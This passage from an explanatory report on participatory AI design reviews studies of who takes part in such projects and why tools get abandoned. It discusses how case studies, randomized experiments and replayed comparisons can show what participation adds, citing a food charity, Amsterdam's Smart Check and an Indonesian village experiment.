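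Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money, or had managers with other priorities. One doubted that companies were willing to change course. Participation is therefore limited by resources and company priorities, as well as by researchers not knowing how to involve people.

*RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 37 projects, found a similar pattern in who takes part. Some of the projects were drawn from earlier reviews, including Delgado and colleagues'. Most projects recruited people who would use the system or who produced its data, and fewer recruited the people it would make decisions about.

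Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, three of whom said that organisations had stopped using tools the researchers had built for them. Sometimes the researchers had moved to another university, and sometimes the organisation had changed how it collected data. Some partners still benefited, for example by gaining funding or better records. Five people from the reviewers' own networks can't show how often tools are abandoned, but their accounts are a reason to check what happened to a system a year later, as well as how participants felt when their involvement ended.

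### Finding out what participation adds

A single case can disprove a general claim. The food charity's project shows that people with no programming background can build models that predict their own choices well. Smart Check shows that a city can consult experts, test for bias and correct it, and still see bias return when the system goes live. Cases can also show why something happened, as when the charity's staff found that they had misjudged their drivers.

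Case studies can't show how much participation improved a system without some idea of how the system would have turned out otherwise. The people who run these projects also tend to judge them, and a consultation that had no effect is less likely to be published in a journal. The Indonesian experiment on choosing poor households avoided both problems by randomly assigning villages to different methods. Few AI developers have hundreds of separate communities where they can try different versions of a system.

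Smaller comparisons would still be useful, and some would need no new participants. The food charity's researchers could replay the same 1,760 donations using only the three employees' models, then add the other groups' models one group at a time to see what each changed. Amsterdam could have scored the same past applications with and without the variables the Participation Council objected to, and compared who got flagged.
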